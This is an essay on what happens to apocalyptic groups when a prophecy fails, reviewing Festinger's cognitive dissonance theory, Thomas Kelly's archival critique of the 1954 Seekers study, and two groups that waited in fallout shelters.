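# What happens to apocalyptic groups when the prophecy fails, and whether it tells us anything about forecasters of AI catastrophe

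## Key terms and the theory of cognitive dissonance

An apocalyptic group is one whose members expect the world, or the present order of things, to end soon. Some of these groups name a date, and some members go on believing after it passes and nothing happens. Social scientists use the term "disconfirmation" for any event that plainly shows a prediction to be false, including the passing of such a date. Since the 1950s they have followed a number of these groups through a disconfirmation to see who leaves, who stays and whether anyone becomes more certain.

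Findings about apocalyptic groups whose prophecies failed may also apply to a newer kind of forecaster, the researchers who expect catastrophe from artificial intelligence and give rough dates for it. Before applying the findings to these researchers, it helps to know exactly what was found, and the literature is less clear about this than its fame would suggest.

The founding work is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, who posed as believers in a small flying-saucer group near Chicago, the Seekers. Their opening chapter, reprinted in Jon R. Stone's anthology *Expecting Armageddon* (2013), lays out the theory before the evidence from Chicago. Kelly (2025) disputes that evidence in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, arguing from archival papers that the group gave up its beliefs and dissolved. The theory still needs its own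 explanation because later researchers took their questions from it.

### Cognitive dissonance

Cognitive dissonance is Festinger's term for the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with what one has done. He thought that, like hunger, it varies in strength and pushes a person to relieve it. By a "cognition" he meant any piece of knowledge or opinion about the world, oneself or one's own behavior. Two cognitions are dissonant if, considering only those two, the opposite of one would follow from the other.

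Take a man who sold his house because the world was going to end on Tuesday. On Wednesday he knows that he sold the house, and he knows that the world is still there. How bad this is for him depends on everything else he believes that bears on the sale. Festinger's rule, which he published in 1957, amounts to a fraction:

dissonance = weight of the conflicting cognitions ÷ weight of all the relevant cognitions, conflicting and agreeing

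The weights stand for importance. Festinger admitted that nobody could list all of a person's cognitions, so the fraction is an aid to reasoning, not a way to measure people. It shows three ways the man can reduce his dissonance. He can change one of the conflicting items, by buying the house back (probably impossible) or by ceasing to believe. He can decide that the house never mattered much. Or he can leave the conflicting items as they are and add agreeing ones. Suppose the conflicting items weigh 6 and the agreeing ones 4, so the dissonance is 0.6. A new explanation of why Tuesday passed quietly, and new friends who accept it, might add 5 to the agreeing side. The dissonance then falls to 6/15, or 0.4, even though the facts about Tuesday are the same. Festinger's everyday example was the buyer of a disappointing new car who tries to persuade his friends that it is the best make on the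 market.

Dissonance between two cognitions can grow only until the weaker one gives way. People correct most mistakes at that point, as when someone expects rain, sees sunshine and drops the expectation without a struggle. Because the theory covers both this ordinary correction of error and the refusal to correct it, Festinger and his colleagues needed to say when to expect each.

### The five conditions

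Festinger, Riecken and Schachter expected believers to become more fervent after a disconfirmation if five conditions were all met.

1. The believer holds the belief with deep conviction, and it affects how he acts. A loosely held opinion would simply give way.
2. He has committed himself to it through some important step that is hard to undo, such as giving away his possessions or announcing the date in public. The more important the step and the harder it is to reverse, the greater the commitment. Mockery from outsiders adds to it, since leaving now means admitting to the mockers that they were right.
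3. The prediction is specific enough, and concerned enough with the real world, for events to refute it. Someone who expects the end "in God's good time" never has to face a Wednesday.
4. The refutation arrives, it is undeniable, and the believer recognizes it. Without that recognition he has no conflict to resolve.
5. He has the support of fellow believers. The three psychologists doubted that an isolated person could withstand evidence of this strength.

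Conviction and commitment make a belief hard to give up, while the undeniable failure of a specific prediction presses the believer to abandon it. Because the believer might still do so, *When Prophecy Fails* also lists social support as a condition, one that determines whether the belief survives. Other believers face the same problem at the same time, and they can offer one another agreement and a shared explanation. Converts add to this support, and the belief starts to seem true again as more people accept it.

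The theory therefore predicts that after the failure, believers will be more convinced and will proselytize more, meaning they will try harder to win new believers. Either response is commonly called doubling down. A group that believes and recruits exactly as much as before has not doubled down. The prediction is surprising because evidence against a belief ought to weaken it, and people who have just been wrong in public might be expected to keep quiet for a while.

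The prediction is worded more loosely than it first appears. Early in the chapter, *When Prophecy Fails* says that such a believer will "frequently" emerge more convinced than ever, and that he "may" also show new fervor about converting others. After stating the conditions, it predicts that the belief will "be maintained" and that proselytizing will increase, and the increase in proselytizing is the prediction it proposes to test. If a group's members became somewhat less convinced but recruited harder, the result would support that prediction while contradicting the earlier claim about conviction.

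A second weakness is that outsiders cannot easily tell how deep a group's conviction is. If the group falls apart after its date, a defender of the theory can always conclude that the conviction was not deep enough or the support not strong enough. Researchers can prevent this only by judging, before the date arrives, whether the group meets the theory's conditions.

*When Prophecy Fails* gives several historical examples before turning to its own case. In the second century, Montanus drew so many followers to Pepuza in Asia Minor to await the return of Christ that a new town grew up there, and the delay strengthened the movement. In the sixteenth century, the Anabaptist preacher Hoffmann announced that the end would begin in 1533. When the year passed without it, the Dutch Anabaptists sent out missionaries, which according to Festinger and his co-authors they had never done before. One preacher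 baptized a hundred people in Amsterdam in a single day in February 1534. In 1648, a year in which many Jews expected the Messiah, Sabbatai Zevi of Smyrna told a small circle of disciples that he was the Messiah. After the expected miracles did not come, he made the claim known to the whole community, whose rabbis banned him.

These stories are suggestive but poor evidence of what happens in a believer's mind. The historian whom the authors quote on the Anabaptists mentions that a two-year halt to baptisms was ending as 1533 closed, so a burst of baptisms in early 1534 is roughly what one would expect with or without dissonance. The burst also came under a new prophet, Jan Matthysz, who had his own message, and many of the people baptized that winter had presumably staked nothing on 1533. The Sabbatai Zevi story is about a leader's conduct, and the authors concede that little information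 survives about the years right after 1648. The Montanist example shows that a movement lasted, but not that its members became more certain of their beliefs.

### Four different outcomes

"The group kept its faith" can refer to at least four things: whether members still believe the specific prediction, perhaps with a corrected date; whether they still accept the wider worldview it came from; whether they put more or less effort into recruiting; and whether the group survives. Writers on failed prophecy often take evidence about one of these as evidence about another.

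A failed prophecy can affect a group's recruiting, beliefs and survival differently. Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues (1997), in *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy*, followed a small Baha'i sect in Montana whose leader predicted a nuclear war for 29 April 1980 and set further dates over the next fifteen years. They judged that the sect met all five conditions in 1980. Its vigorous recruiting stopped after that prediction failed. Belief in the dates faded more slowly, and by 1996 the researchers could find only one member who still placed much weight on them. The others still believed in the leader's mission. The sect was still holding meetings, although its branches in two other states had disbanded after 1980.

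The answer also depends on whether one looks at the sect's leaders or its ordinary members. After each failure, the leaders issued new press releases and urged members to find converts, much as the theory predicts, but the ordinary members mostly did not behave this way. A researcher who relied on the press releases would have reported that the group had become more committed.

Later studies picked different outcomes from this menu. In Kelly's account of the attempts to repeat the 1956 result, Hardyck and Braden looked in 1962 for lasting conviction together with proselytizing, Zygmunt (1970) and Singelenberg (1989) examined proselytizing among Jehovah's Witnesses, and Balch's first report on the Montana sect, in 1983, took in its size, conviction and enthusiasm. Kelly counts all of these as failures to replicate. That seems fair as far as recruiting goes, but they are not four tests of one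 proposition. The slippage runs in the other direction too. Kelly quotes a review of 1999 in which Dawson credited Festinger and his colleagues with having rightly predicted that many groups would survive a failed prophecy. Survival is the easiest of the four outcomes to observe, and it is not what the five conditions were meant to predict. A group can last for decades with shaken members who never approach a stranger. It can also break up while its former members go on believing at home. (Counts of survival have a further problem in survivorship bias, the error of judging all groups by those that lasted long enough for someone to study them.)

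### The composition effect

A researcher who sticks to one outcome and measures it well can still reach the wrong conclusion by measuring only the group. The average belief in a group can change because individuals change their minds (within-person change) or because people leave and join, even if nobody changes their mind (the composition effect).

In a hypothetical group of 100 people, each member rates his conviction from 0 to 10 on the day before the prophesied date. Forty rate it 9 and sixty rate it 4, so the average is 6.0. After the date passes, 10 of the strong believers and 45 of the weak ones leave.

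| | Strong believers | Weak believers | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the date | 40 people at 9 | 60 people at 4 | 6.0 |
| After 55 people leave | 30 people at 9 | 15 people at 4 | 7.3 |
| If everyone who stayed also loses a point | 30 people at 8 | 15 people at 3 | 6.3 |

In the middle row, the average has risen by more than a point although no one believes more than before. In the bottom row, everyone who stayed believes less than before, yet the average is still higher than it was at the start. Those who stayed would each have to lose more than 1.3 points before the average fell below its level on the eve of the failure. A visitor who compared the averages from before and after would wrongly report that disconfirmation had strengthened the members' faith.

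This result requires only that weak believers leave at a higher rate than strong ones, as one would expect. Believers have described this selection process themselves. Balch and colleagues report that the leader of the Montana sect, to give his followers a reason to stay, compared his failed date to the early warnings of Noah, which he said had separated the "sheep from the goats" until only the pure of heart remained.

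The same illusion can arise with recruiting. Suppose each strong believer in the imaginary group spends four hours a week looking for converts, each weak one spends one hour, and nobody changes their habits after the date. The average rises from 2.2 hours to 3.0, while the total falls from 220 hours to 135. New members can also raise the average. If a few hundred enthusiasts join after the failure, as seems to have happened in Holland in 1534, the movement will be more fervent on average even if the existing members are not.

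To tell the two kinds of change apart, a study has to question the same people before and after the date, including those who leave. People who have just lived through the failure don't reliably remember how sure they were before it. Former members are harder to study because they have stopped coming to meetings and may not want to discuss the matter. Balch and colleagues had observers in the sect before and after several of its dates, which is more than most researchers have managed. Even so, they held 47 formal interviews with members, but only three group interviews with six former members and three individual interviews with high-ranking defectors. In the imaginary group, suppose that the 55 who left have dropped to a conviction of 1 and the 45 who stayed have each lost a point. A researcher who interviewed only those 45 would find that the average had risen from 6.0 to 6.3, while one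 who interviewed all 100 would find that it had fallen to 3.4.

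## The Seekers, 1954

Festinger, Riecken and Schachter, whose study began this literature, had observers among the Seekers before the predicted date, on the night itself and for some weeks afterwards. They could therefore follow the same people through the failure, which most later studies did not do. But the observers' conduct in the group is now the main reason to doubt the result.

### The published account

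Dorothy Martin, a housewife in the Chicago suburb of Oak Park, believed that beings from other planets wrote messages through her hand, a practice that occultists call automatic writing. According to We Are the Mutants' *There Is No Advantage to Thinking* (2018), the senders came from a planet called Clarion and included an "Elder Brother" and Sananda, who was also Jesus. In 1954 Martin met Charles Laughead, a staff physician at Michigan State in East Lansing, and his wife Lillian. The couple had once been medical missionaries in Egypt, and they had taken up the occult and flying saucers before they met her. Charles had talked at length with George Adamski, who was famous for claiming to have met a man from Venus. The Laugheads ran a discussion group in East Lansing and passed Martin's messages on to it. (Festinger and his co-authors changed the names of everyone they studied, so Martin appears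 in their book as "Marian Keech" and the Laugheads as "the Armstrongs".)

According to the messages Martin received, a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and flying saucers would collect her followers the day before. Laughead sent announcements to editors and publishers in August and September. After reading a story in a Chicago newspaper, the three psychologists joined the group, posing as believers. They also paid several observers to do the same.

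The group was small, and its members varied widely in their belief. We Are the Mutants puts its usual size at 10 to 20. The East Lansing meetings drew a wider circle of 33 people, of whom the psychologists judged only eight to be heavily committed and seven more to be somewhat doubtful. The remaining 18 could "hardly be called members", and their views ranged from partial acceptance to almost complete skepticism.

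By mid-December Laughead had lost his job for pressing his beliefs on students, and newspapers were mocking the prediction. The believers gathered in Martin's house turned most reporters away. They rehearsed a password ("I left my hat at home"), prepared stamped envelopes as passports, and removed all the metal from their clothes. One pick-up had already failed by 18 December. More than once before the morning of the 21st, Martin told everyone to hurry out to the back yard, and each time they came back in.

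Early that morning Martin wrote down what became known as the Christmas message, that God had called off the flood because her group had spread so much light. She suggested telling the press, and the members eagerly agreed. They contacted the newspapers they had been avoiding and announced that they would sing carols on Christmas Eve, hoping the saucers were only late. The saucers did not come then either. The group scattered soon afterwards. Martin left the Chicago area under threat of commitment to a mental hospital, and the Laugheads were fighting to keep their children.

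*When Prophecy Fails* (Festinger, Riecken and Schachter, 1956) reports that of the eleven followers who faced the failure at Martin's house, two gave up their belief entirely, both of them lightly committed from the start. Five, including Martin and the Laugheads, kept a faith that was "firm, unshaken, and lasting". The followers from East Lansing who had gone home for the holidays, many of them students, spent the 21st alone or among nonbelievers. Most of these gave up the belief or held it less firmly, and they did not start recruiting. The book takes this difference as evidence that believers need one another's company to keep their faith when a prophecy fails.

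That comparison is much weaker than it looks. The followers who travelled to a Chicago suburb to meet a flying saucer were more committed than those who went home for Christmas, so the authors were comparing strong believers in company with weaker believers alone. Either difference could have produced the result. The figure of two defectors, which The Skeptic's Dictionary repeats, also leaves out those who had already left. A new follower whom the authors call "Manya" went out for a drink with her boyfriend after the first missed pick-up and never returned. The eleven were those who remained after several disappointments, so the composition effect had begun before anyone counted them.

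### Recruiting before the date

Thomas Kelly, a political scientist by training who works outside any university, became suspicious of the book while reading it. He told The Debrief, in *Alarm Bells Went Off*, that one chapter described the group as hardly recruiting, while the next introduced a publisher who members hoped would print a book of their teachings. He then went to Festinger's papers at the University of Michigan, where a newly unsealed box holds the observers' notes, transcripts, telephone logs and copies of Martin's messages. He has put redacted scans of his archival sources online so other scholars can check his reading.

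Kelly first disputes the book's account of recruiting before the prophecy failed. The book's main claim is that recruiting rose afterward, so it needed to show that recruiting had been low before. It describes a single short effort in August and September 1954, followed by secrecy. Kelly found a campaign that had begun months earlier and never really stopped. In April, Martin's messages told her to look for "little fishes", apparently an allusion to the "fishers of men" in the Gospels, and in May they told her to "spread the news". Charles Laughead told an observer that the aliens had assigned Lillian to send copies of the messages to every flying-saucer club she could reach, and had assigned him to organize the publicity.

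They did much of this. Charles wrote up one of the messages for *Roundhouse*, a saucer magazine, in May. *Roundhouse* printed his August announcement in September, with a promise of a forthcoming book, and ran a sequel in October, although Festinger and his co-authors thought that none of the announcement's fifty-odd recipients had published it. Martin taught local schoolchildren about the space people until parents' groups objected and, she believed, the police began following her. She told the observers that her job until the cataclysm was to gather in the recruits, though "recruits" was the observers' paraphrase. In another set of notes, Festinger and Schachter describe Laughead and others telling five teenage boys that only 144,000 people would be saved, in what the two psychologists called "a vigorous attempt to sell those kids".

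Some of this evidence is weaker because its timing is ambiguous. On 18 December Riecken noted that newspaper publicity had led to "a great deal of proselytizing", and the next day's notes describe Martin handing visitors over to "lieutenants" because she could not manage them all. Kelly counts both as recruiting before the failure, but the first pick-up had already been missed, so a defender of the book could count them as recruiting after a failure. Kelly objects that the researchers shifted the dividing line between before and after whenever it suited them, and he has a good example. In early December a salesman of cemetery plots called at the house, and Martin and a follower explained their beliefs to him for more than an hour. On the 18th an Air Force sergeant called, and Martin lectured him for more than an hour and a half. The researchers treated the first visit as part of a period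 of little recruiting and the second as an example of the new zeal. The material from April to November doesn't have this ambiguity, and it is enough to refute the claim that the group had made only one brief effort.

The evidence is not enough to show that recruiting failed to rise, because neither side has a count of hours or approaches before and after the 21st. The clearest change is in how the group treated reporters. Kelly suggests that before the 21st the members were too busy preparing for a journey into space to talk to hostile newspapers, and that afterwards they wanted their own version in print. This is plausible, but so is the book's explanation, and calling a newspaper to defend yourself may also win converts. The notes do show that any burst of proselytizing lasted about four days. When an observer named Marsh Ray arrived on Christmas Day, he found the members waiting for a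 sign, with nobody in charge and no recruiting that he could see.

### "Brother Henry"

In the book, the psychologists say they probably had some effect on so small a group but stayed as passive as circumstances allowed. The notes make this hard to believe of Riecken. At a meeting in November, the members meditated to music until he arrived from Minneapolis. Martin introduced him as "Brother Henry", a title she gave nobody else that evening, and asked whether he had a message for them. "Bertha", a follower who also channeled spirits, later begged him to take her hand in prayer. In early December, Martin told him that he was a close friend of Sananda and that no one was to contradict him. When Bertha told him he would be a guide to many people, he replied that he belonged to two mystical brotherhoods. He wrote in his notes that he could probably have taken over the movement with any kind of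 message. A few days before the flood, Martin told him he was the favorite son of God.

Riecken's part in the night of 20–21 December matters most, because the book's claim about belief depends heavily on that night. According to Kelly's reconstruction from the notes, the saucers failed to arrive and Martin produced a new message to explain why. Riecken called it "pretty dense", pressed the members to admit that the prophecy had failed, and walked out. Charles Laughead followed him out. Martin wept, warned of black beasts breathing germs into people, and begged the others to stay together. Outside, Riecken told Laughead that he was losing his faith and asked for help.

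Laughead answered with a long speech that resembled the first chapter of *When Prophecy Fails*. He said that he had given up nearly everything and "cut every bridge", and so could not "afford to doubt". Riecken thanked Laughead for giving him just what he was looking for. Then he went back in, took Laughead by both hands and declared that his own doubts were gone. According to Festinger's notes, Martin "brightened up fantastically" and began to write the Christmas message.

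Kelly concludes that Riecken drove the despair, the speech and the message. Riecken himself noted that he had "precipitated what seems to have been quite a scene". It seems beyond dispute that he influenced the outcome, but it does not follow that there would have been no rationalization without him. Martin was already trying to rescue the prophecy without his help, and had written one explanation before he objected. His rejection of it and his return affected which explanation she settled on and perhaps whether anyone was still listening.

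The speech is poor evidence for a different reason. Laughead was comforting Riecken, whom he took for a distressed fellow believer and, on Martin's word, an exalted one. People in that position often sound surer than they are, and Laughead admitted that he had struggled with his own faith in recent months. He also said that he would go on believing even if the group had to tell reporters the next day that it had been mistaken. So he could imagine giving up his belief in the flood, but he was apparently holding on to something larger, perhaps his mission or his trust in the beings who had sent the messages.

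Riecken used his rank again in January. He told the group he was the "earthly verifier", whose task was to compare the members' accounts with what the Space Brothers already knew, and used this as a pretext to interview everyone. He also gained access to a box of Martin's sealed prophecies, bound it with a "Seal of Protection" and gave it to Don Salzman, one of the paid observers. In the book, the box is held by "Mark", a sincere believer who wants his own papers out of it but dares not break the seal. The authors offer this as an example of belief surviving disconfirmation. Kelly thinks they apparently made the incident up, and he is probably right unless the box changed hands at some point. This would be worse than anything else he found, since his other charges are mostly about things the authors left out or played down.

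### The paid observers

Elizabeth Williams, who watched the East Lansing members, introduced herself to the Laugheads with a story about a mystical dream in which a luminous man rescued her from a flood. They liked it so much that she told it again and expanded the part about the flood. Later she performed automatic writing for one of the women in the group and passed off the results as messages from extraterrestrials. When the woman doubted her powers, Williams regretted not picking up more inside information from Chicago to make the act convincing.

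These inventions reached Martin. In another set of notes, the observers record her saying that new people kept arriving in strange ways. Her two examples were Williams and a second observer, Frank Nall, and she took them as independent confirmation of her prophecy. At about the same time, a follower in Chicago was marveling at the unexplained arrival of two observers there. The researchers had helped to produce some of the conviction they were measuring.

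Kelly also says that Riecken fabricated psychic messages, but the examples in his article don't fully support this. They show Riecken claiming a spiritual rank and, in January, a mission from the Space Brothers. They don't show him channeling a message on or before the night the prophecy failed, and his remark about taking over the movement implies that he had none to deliver in early December. The evidence for invented automatic writing concerns Williams.

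The most troubling episode concerns the Laugheads' children and has little to do with the theory. Charles Laughead's sister feared that he and his wife were so absorbed in flying saucers that they would neglect the children, and she asked a psychologist from the university to visit the house. Williams, who by mid-December was constantly there and helped with the children, met the psychologist first. She explained that she was an undercover researcher, said that senior people at the university supported the study, and told the psychologist to stop her inquiry and check the story with her own boss. A university administrator then told the psychologist to drop the case. After the flood failed to arrive, the eldest daughter wanted to travel to Chicago to fetch her parents, and Williams and Nall invoked Sananda to keep her in Michigan. Nall also took the Laugheads' son out for a drive, partly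 to give a probate court officer time to reach the house before the son could leave with his younger sister. The court had already taken custody of her because someone had accused her father of insanity.

Marsh Ray kept reassuring the group without meaning to. He refused to give guidance when a member begged for it, but Martin told him this was their happiest Christmas "because YOU have come" and later asked him for his message from space.

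The Debrief estimates that the psychologists and their paid observers made up about a third of the membership. This damages the study as a test of the theory, because support from fellow believers is one of the five conditions and the psychologists were supplying it themselves. Overall, their presence probably made the group hold on longer, although Riecken's mockery on the night is an exception. Kelly points out that the group collapsed despite this influence. It would probably have fared no better without the observers.

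### How many believed

A year after *When Prophecy Fails*, Festinger retold the story in *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* (1957) and left out most of the doubters. He described a group of 25 to 30 people who "believed completely" in the messages. He wrote that skepticism was "quite rare" and turned up only in people who had not joined by choice, such as the 17-year-old daughter of one of the leaders. After the prophecy failed, he wrote, the group's conviction did not seem to waver, "at least on the surface".

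Kelly compares this with the 1956 figures and asks which account is true. The two totals need not describe the same people, because the earlier one covers only the East Lansing meetings. Festinger would have arrived at 25 to 30 if he had left out the eighteen hangers-on and added the eight committed members and the seven doubters to ten or fifteen people from Oak Park. But roughly a quarter of that group would still have been the seven doubters, who did not have "complete faith."

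The difference matters because most psychologists learned about the Seekers through the theory rather than the account of what happened in Martin's living room. The 1957 version describes a united group that stayed united. The 1956 version, which includes the departures and the eighteen near-strangers, describes a small core and a loose crowd around it. Most of the crowd had staked little on the flood. They did not meet the theory's first two conditions, so their loss of interest is not evidence for or against it, and the test depended on perhaps a dozen people.

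### Did Martin recant?

Kelly insists above all that the believers soon gave up the prophecy. His best evidence comes from Gray Barker, who edited *The Saucerian*, a UFO magazine, and interviewed Martin and Charles Laughead for a 1955 article. Martin told him that she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically". Laughead said, "I think maybe it was our spirits that were lifted". Neither defended the Christmas message. Within two years Martin told an Arizona newspaper that even someone who received messages from extraterrestrials could not know the hour of a cataclysm, citing the New Testament.

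Kelly calls this recanting, but to recant is to say you were wrong, and neither of them told Barker that. Laughead's remark closely fits what J. Gordon Melton, a historian of American religion, later named spiritualization, the claim that the predicted event did happen but invisibly. The saucers were supposed to lift up the faithful, and in his account they had done so spiritually. Martin's remark is evasive in a different way, because it concerns what she had expected rather than what happened. It is also hard to believe, since she had sent people out into the yard that night to board a saucer. The Debrief, which credits Martin with the idea of a spiritual lifting as well, finds the reality "more nuanced than a simple admission of error". Kelly himself found no record that either of the Laugheads formally recanted.

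Still, the two remarks count against the book more than against Kelly. *When Prophecy Fails* claimed that the leaders' faith in the prophecy had lasted, but within about a year they were playing it down to a friendly reporter who would have printed a defence. The statement in Arizona that nobody can know the hour goes further, because it amounts to giving up on predicting dates, whatever Martin privately thought about 1954.

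Her later career fits this pattern. She took the name Sister Thedra and taught for decades at Mount Shasta in California and in the Southwest, where she continued to channel Sananda and others. Her followers collected her teachings in twenty-four volumes, and Kelly reports that none of them defends the flood prediction or the Christmas message. One volume's editors say that most of them were too young to remember the years up to 1955 and understand little of what happened then. In an interview with another UFO magazine, she dated her powers from a miraculous cure by Jesus and did not mention Oak Park. The Laugheads were just as quiet about it. In February 1955, two months after the flood date, Lillian wrote in *Mystic Magazine* about the symbols in some supposed alien footprints.

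This silence is good evidence that Martin and the Laugheads stopped promoting the prophecy, but weaker evidence that they stopped believing something had happened that night. People often avoid talking about an old humiliation without having decided that they were wrong.

Martin and both Laugheads kept seeking contact with aliens. They went to Latin America with George Hunt Williamson, another writer on the occult, to study psychic messages from space. In May 1955 the Laugheads and their eldest daughter waited for a different saucer, on the word of a Detroit medium who had been something of a rival to Martin. Kelly argues that none of this counts as holding on to the failed prophecy. Festinger and his colleagues thought the Millerites, whose date for the return of Christ passed in 1844, should have abandoned only the sect's own prediction, not Christianity. By the same standard, the failure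 of Martin's flood prophecy did not refute the Laugheads' belief in saucers, which they held before they met her. This is a correct reading of the 1956 theory, but it makes Kelly's finding narrower than his title suggests. The Laugheads were still waiting for a saucer the following spring, which matters to anyone who wants to know whether a failed date changes how people live.

### The replies

Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO belief, made nearly this objection when The Debrief asked him about the article. He found the emphasis on proselytizing a little narrow and thought Kelly should have paid more attention to how Martin's and the Laugheads' commitment to UFO belief had deepened despite the failure. He also doubted that the study's flaws damaged the idea of cognitive dissonance as much as Kelly supposed, though he agreed that there were ethical problems. Poulomi Saha, who studies cults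 at the University of California, Berkeley, also disputes Kelly's reading. The evidence supports Gulyas's claim that the commitment continued, but it is harder to establish that it deepened. Charles Laughead had already lost a job at Michigan State over his beliefs before he met Martin, and the university had later taken him back, so his commitment can't have been shallow to begin with.

Psychologists who work on dissonance have defended the theory more than the book. After a *New Yorker* article about the affair, headlined "Is Cognitive Dissonance Actually a Thing?", Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones replied in March 2026 with a magazine post for *Psychology Today*, available as QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026). They say the 1956 study relied on highly subjective methods that psychologists now rarely use, and they point to the thousands of experiments done since. One of these,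 by Daniel Batson in 1975, bears directly on failed belief. Batson gave Christians an article that claimed to show that Jesus was not the son of God, and those who believed the article then professed a stronger belief in his divinity.

The post also argues that nothing in the original theory implies that belief will always intensify after a disconfirmation or that the increase will last forever. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it concedes much of the book's argument. Festinger and his colleagues called the leaders' faith "lasting" and used the Seekers to explain how the Millerites and, by implication, the first Christians had carried on after their disappointments. A rise in fervor that ended by Christmas cannot explain why those movements lasted.

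In an online forum discussion of Kelly's article, one commenter joked that if Kelly is right, the best example of Festinger's theory is Festinger himself, who made a prediction, saw events go against it, and set out to win the world over to his theory. Kelly half makes the same joke in his conclusion. But the argument is hard to reconcile with Kelly's other charge, that the misrepresentation was deliberate. People reduce dissonance by persuading themselves, and someone who knowingly publishes a false account has no need to do that. Ambition would explain his conduct well enough.

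The evidence that the authors knowingly misrepresented events is less conclusive than Kelly says. He writes that their notes "leave no option" but to conclude that the misrepresentations were intentional. Riecken almost certainly knew that he was Brother Henry, and the story of the box is hard to explain as an honest mistake. But the error about the August announcement may have been honest, because the authors may not have read *Roundhouse*. They also expected to see a surge of zeal, and may have sincerely read one into a visit from an Air Force sergeant.

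Others had criticized the study before Kelly. The sociologist Dawson (1999) wanted to shift the discussion from Festinger's version of dissonance theory to the many ways in which groups manage a failed prophecy, and he warned against relying on one case in which so many of the adherents were covert researchers. He still listed the Seekers among the groups that survived, at least for a time, but Kelly (2025) rejects that classification in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*. A writer for Discover, working only from the published book, found the investigators the least savory part of the group. Critics could tell from the book that there were too many observers in the house, but they could not learn from it what Riecken's place in the group was or what he did on the night of the 20th.

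### The four outcomes

The case suggests that belief in the specific prediction survived briefly and was then neglected. Martin and some others held to the Christmas message for days, and traces of the belief lasted into January. At a house in Winnetka, where part of the group hid after leaving Oak Park, Martin kept insisting that aliens had stood unrecognized among the onlookers on Christmas Eve. A young follower there told Ray that they had built up to "this terrific thing" and nothing had happened. A woman called "Edna" in the study told the psychologists in January that she was still writing to Martin for messages. The psychologists inferred conviction from what members said, sometimes in answer to Brother Henry. Nobody recorded members' certainty on a common scale before and after the prophecy failed, so the case gives no sound evidence that any of them became more certain.

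The wider worldview held up far better, at least in the three people whose later lives are on record. All three had believed in space people and psychic messages before they discussed a flood, and after the Seekers were gone, they could find many others in the UFO circles of the 1950s who shared those beliefs. Almost nothing is recorded about the other members' later lives. Kelly infers from the silence of Martin's later followers that none of her 1954 circle stayed with her. That is likely, but they could have left her and still kept her ideas.

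The Seekers' recruiting does not support the prediction that Festinger and his colleagues set out to test. The group was eager to talk to the press after the prophecy failed, but only briefly, and it had already been recruiting for months, which the researchers understated. Martin did win new followers later, but for new messages unrelated to December 1954.

The group was breaking up within a week of the date and did not re-form, but the failed prophecy was not its only problem. According to Chicago magazine, Martin faced charges of contributing to the delinquency of minors because some children had trouble sleeping after she talked to them about space travel. On 27 December her husband told everyone to leave the house immediately because the police were coming. *When Prophecy Fails* blames these outside pressures for the collapse and speculates that the movement might otherwise have grown.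 It had no evidence for that. Members did send Martin money for her flight and living expenses, but in Ray's judgment they were not giving to the cause of the sect. Still, with its leader in hiding and its chief organizer defending his sanity in court, the group might well have dissolved even if its members had kept their faith, so the case cannot show how long a group would last if a failed prophecy were its only problem.

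## Two groups that waited in fallout shelters, 1960 and 1980

The Seekers faced police, courts and mocking newspapers as well as a failed prophecy. Two later groups had less trouble with outsiders, so it is easier to see what the failure itself did to them. Both expected a nuclear war, went into fallout shelters to survive it, and came out to find the world undamaged. The psychologists Hardyck and Braden described one group in their 1962 paper *Prophecy Fails Again*. Robert Balch and his co-workers followed the other, a Baha'i sect in Montana, from 1980 to 1996.

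### The Church of the True Word

Hardyck and Braden's group was a Pentecostal congregation known in the literature as the Church of the True Word. In *When The Bombs Drop*, Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins (1983) compare it with the group they studied in Montana. By their account, 135 True Word believers entered the shelters, and 103 stayed for 42 days, until their prophet, a Mrs. Shepard, told them to come out.

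This was probably the Full Gospel Assembly of Benson, a small town in Arizona, though the identification is an inference from the dates and numbers. According to Time magazine, the whole sect vanished from Benson on 4 July, leaving behind about thirty houses, a stucco church and a number of new station wagons. Beato, in *The Eternal Fallout Shelter*, has about a hundred members resurfacing on 16 August after 42 days. (He gives the year as 1961, but newspapers had carried the story in July 1960.)

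Police with search warrants broke into one member's house on 6 July, The Press reported in *Sect Members Hide From ‘Prophesied’ Nuclear Attack* (1960). They found a trapdoor in the floor of a bedroom closet and a second one beneath it. After a lot of knocking, Glenn Scott answered from a concrete-lined shelter ten feet deep, which he was sharing with his wife, their five children and about fifteen other people. Annoyed, he said they were only following the government's civil defence advice to everyone, and he scoffed at reports that his church thought the world was ending. They believed divine prophecy had revealed a coming Soviet attack. The city attorney, who had wanted to check on the children, called them "good people" and left them alone.

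Scott also indicated that the sect would come out on Saturday if there had been no attack by then. If this was Mrs. Shepard's church, most members stayed in the shelters for another five weeks after that Saturday. The theory requires a prediction specific enough for events to refute, but Mrs. Shepard decided when the waiting was over, so she also had some say in when the prophecy had failed.

When the believers came out, they said that God had been testing their faith and using them as an example to warn an apathetic world. They still expected war soon. Their leaders held an impromptu news conference to explain why the attack had not come. They had plenty of chances to win converts but made no effort to do so.

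Later writers have summed this up in opposite ways. Dawson wrote in his 1999 survey that the church survived its failed prophecy "quite well". Kelly writes that Hardyck and Braden looked for enduring conviction and proselytizing and did not find them. According to Balch and colleagues, the members' conviction did endure, or at least they said it did, but they did not proselytize. Kelly's sentence is defensible if he means that conviction and proselytizing did not occur together. But most readers will take it to mean that the believers lost their faith, and nothing in Balch and colleagues' account suggests they did. On this evidence, Dawson is closer to the truth about the church, and Kelly is right that it did not behave as the theory predicts.

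It is harder to say how firm the believers really were. Balch and colleagues object that Hardyck and Braden relied on interviews held afterwards and never watched the group directly. In Montana, members often remembered their reactions quite differently from what observers had seen at the time. The 32 people who left the shelters early were also nearly a quarter of those who went in, so the believers who stayed until the last day were already a selected group when they were interviewed. The finding about recruiting is more reliable, because people who wanted to look steadfast to a visiting psychologist would have had no reason to hide any missionary work.

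Even that finding depends on what counts as recruiting. Festinger and his colleagues' main evidence that the Seekers proselytized was their sudden eagerness to talk to newspapers. By that standard, a news conference should count too, and the two groups look more alike than researchers have portrayed them.

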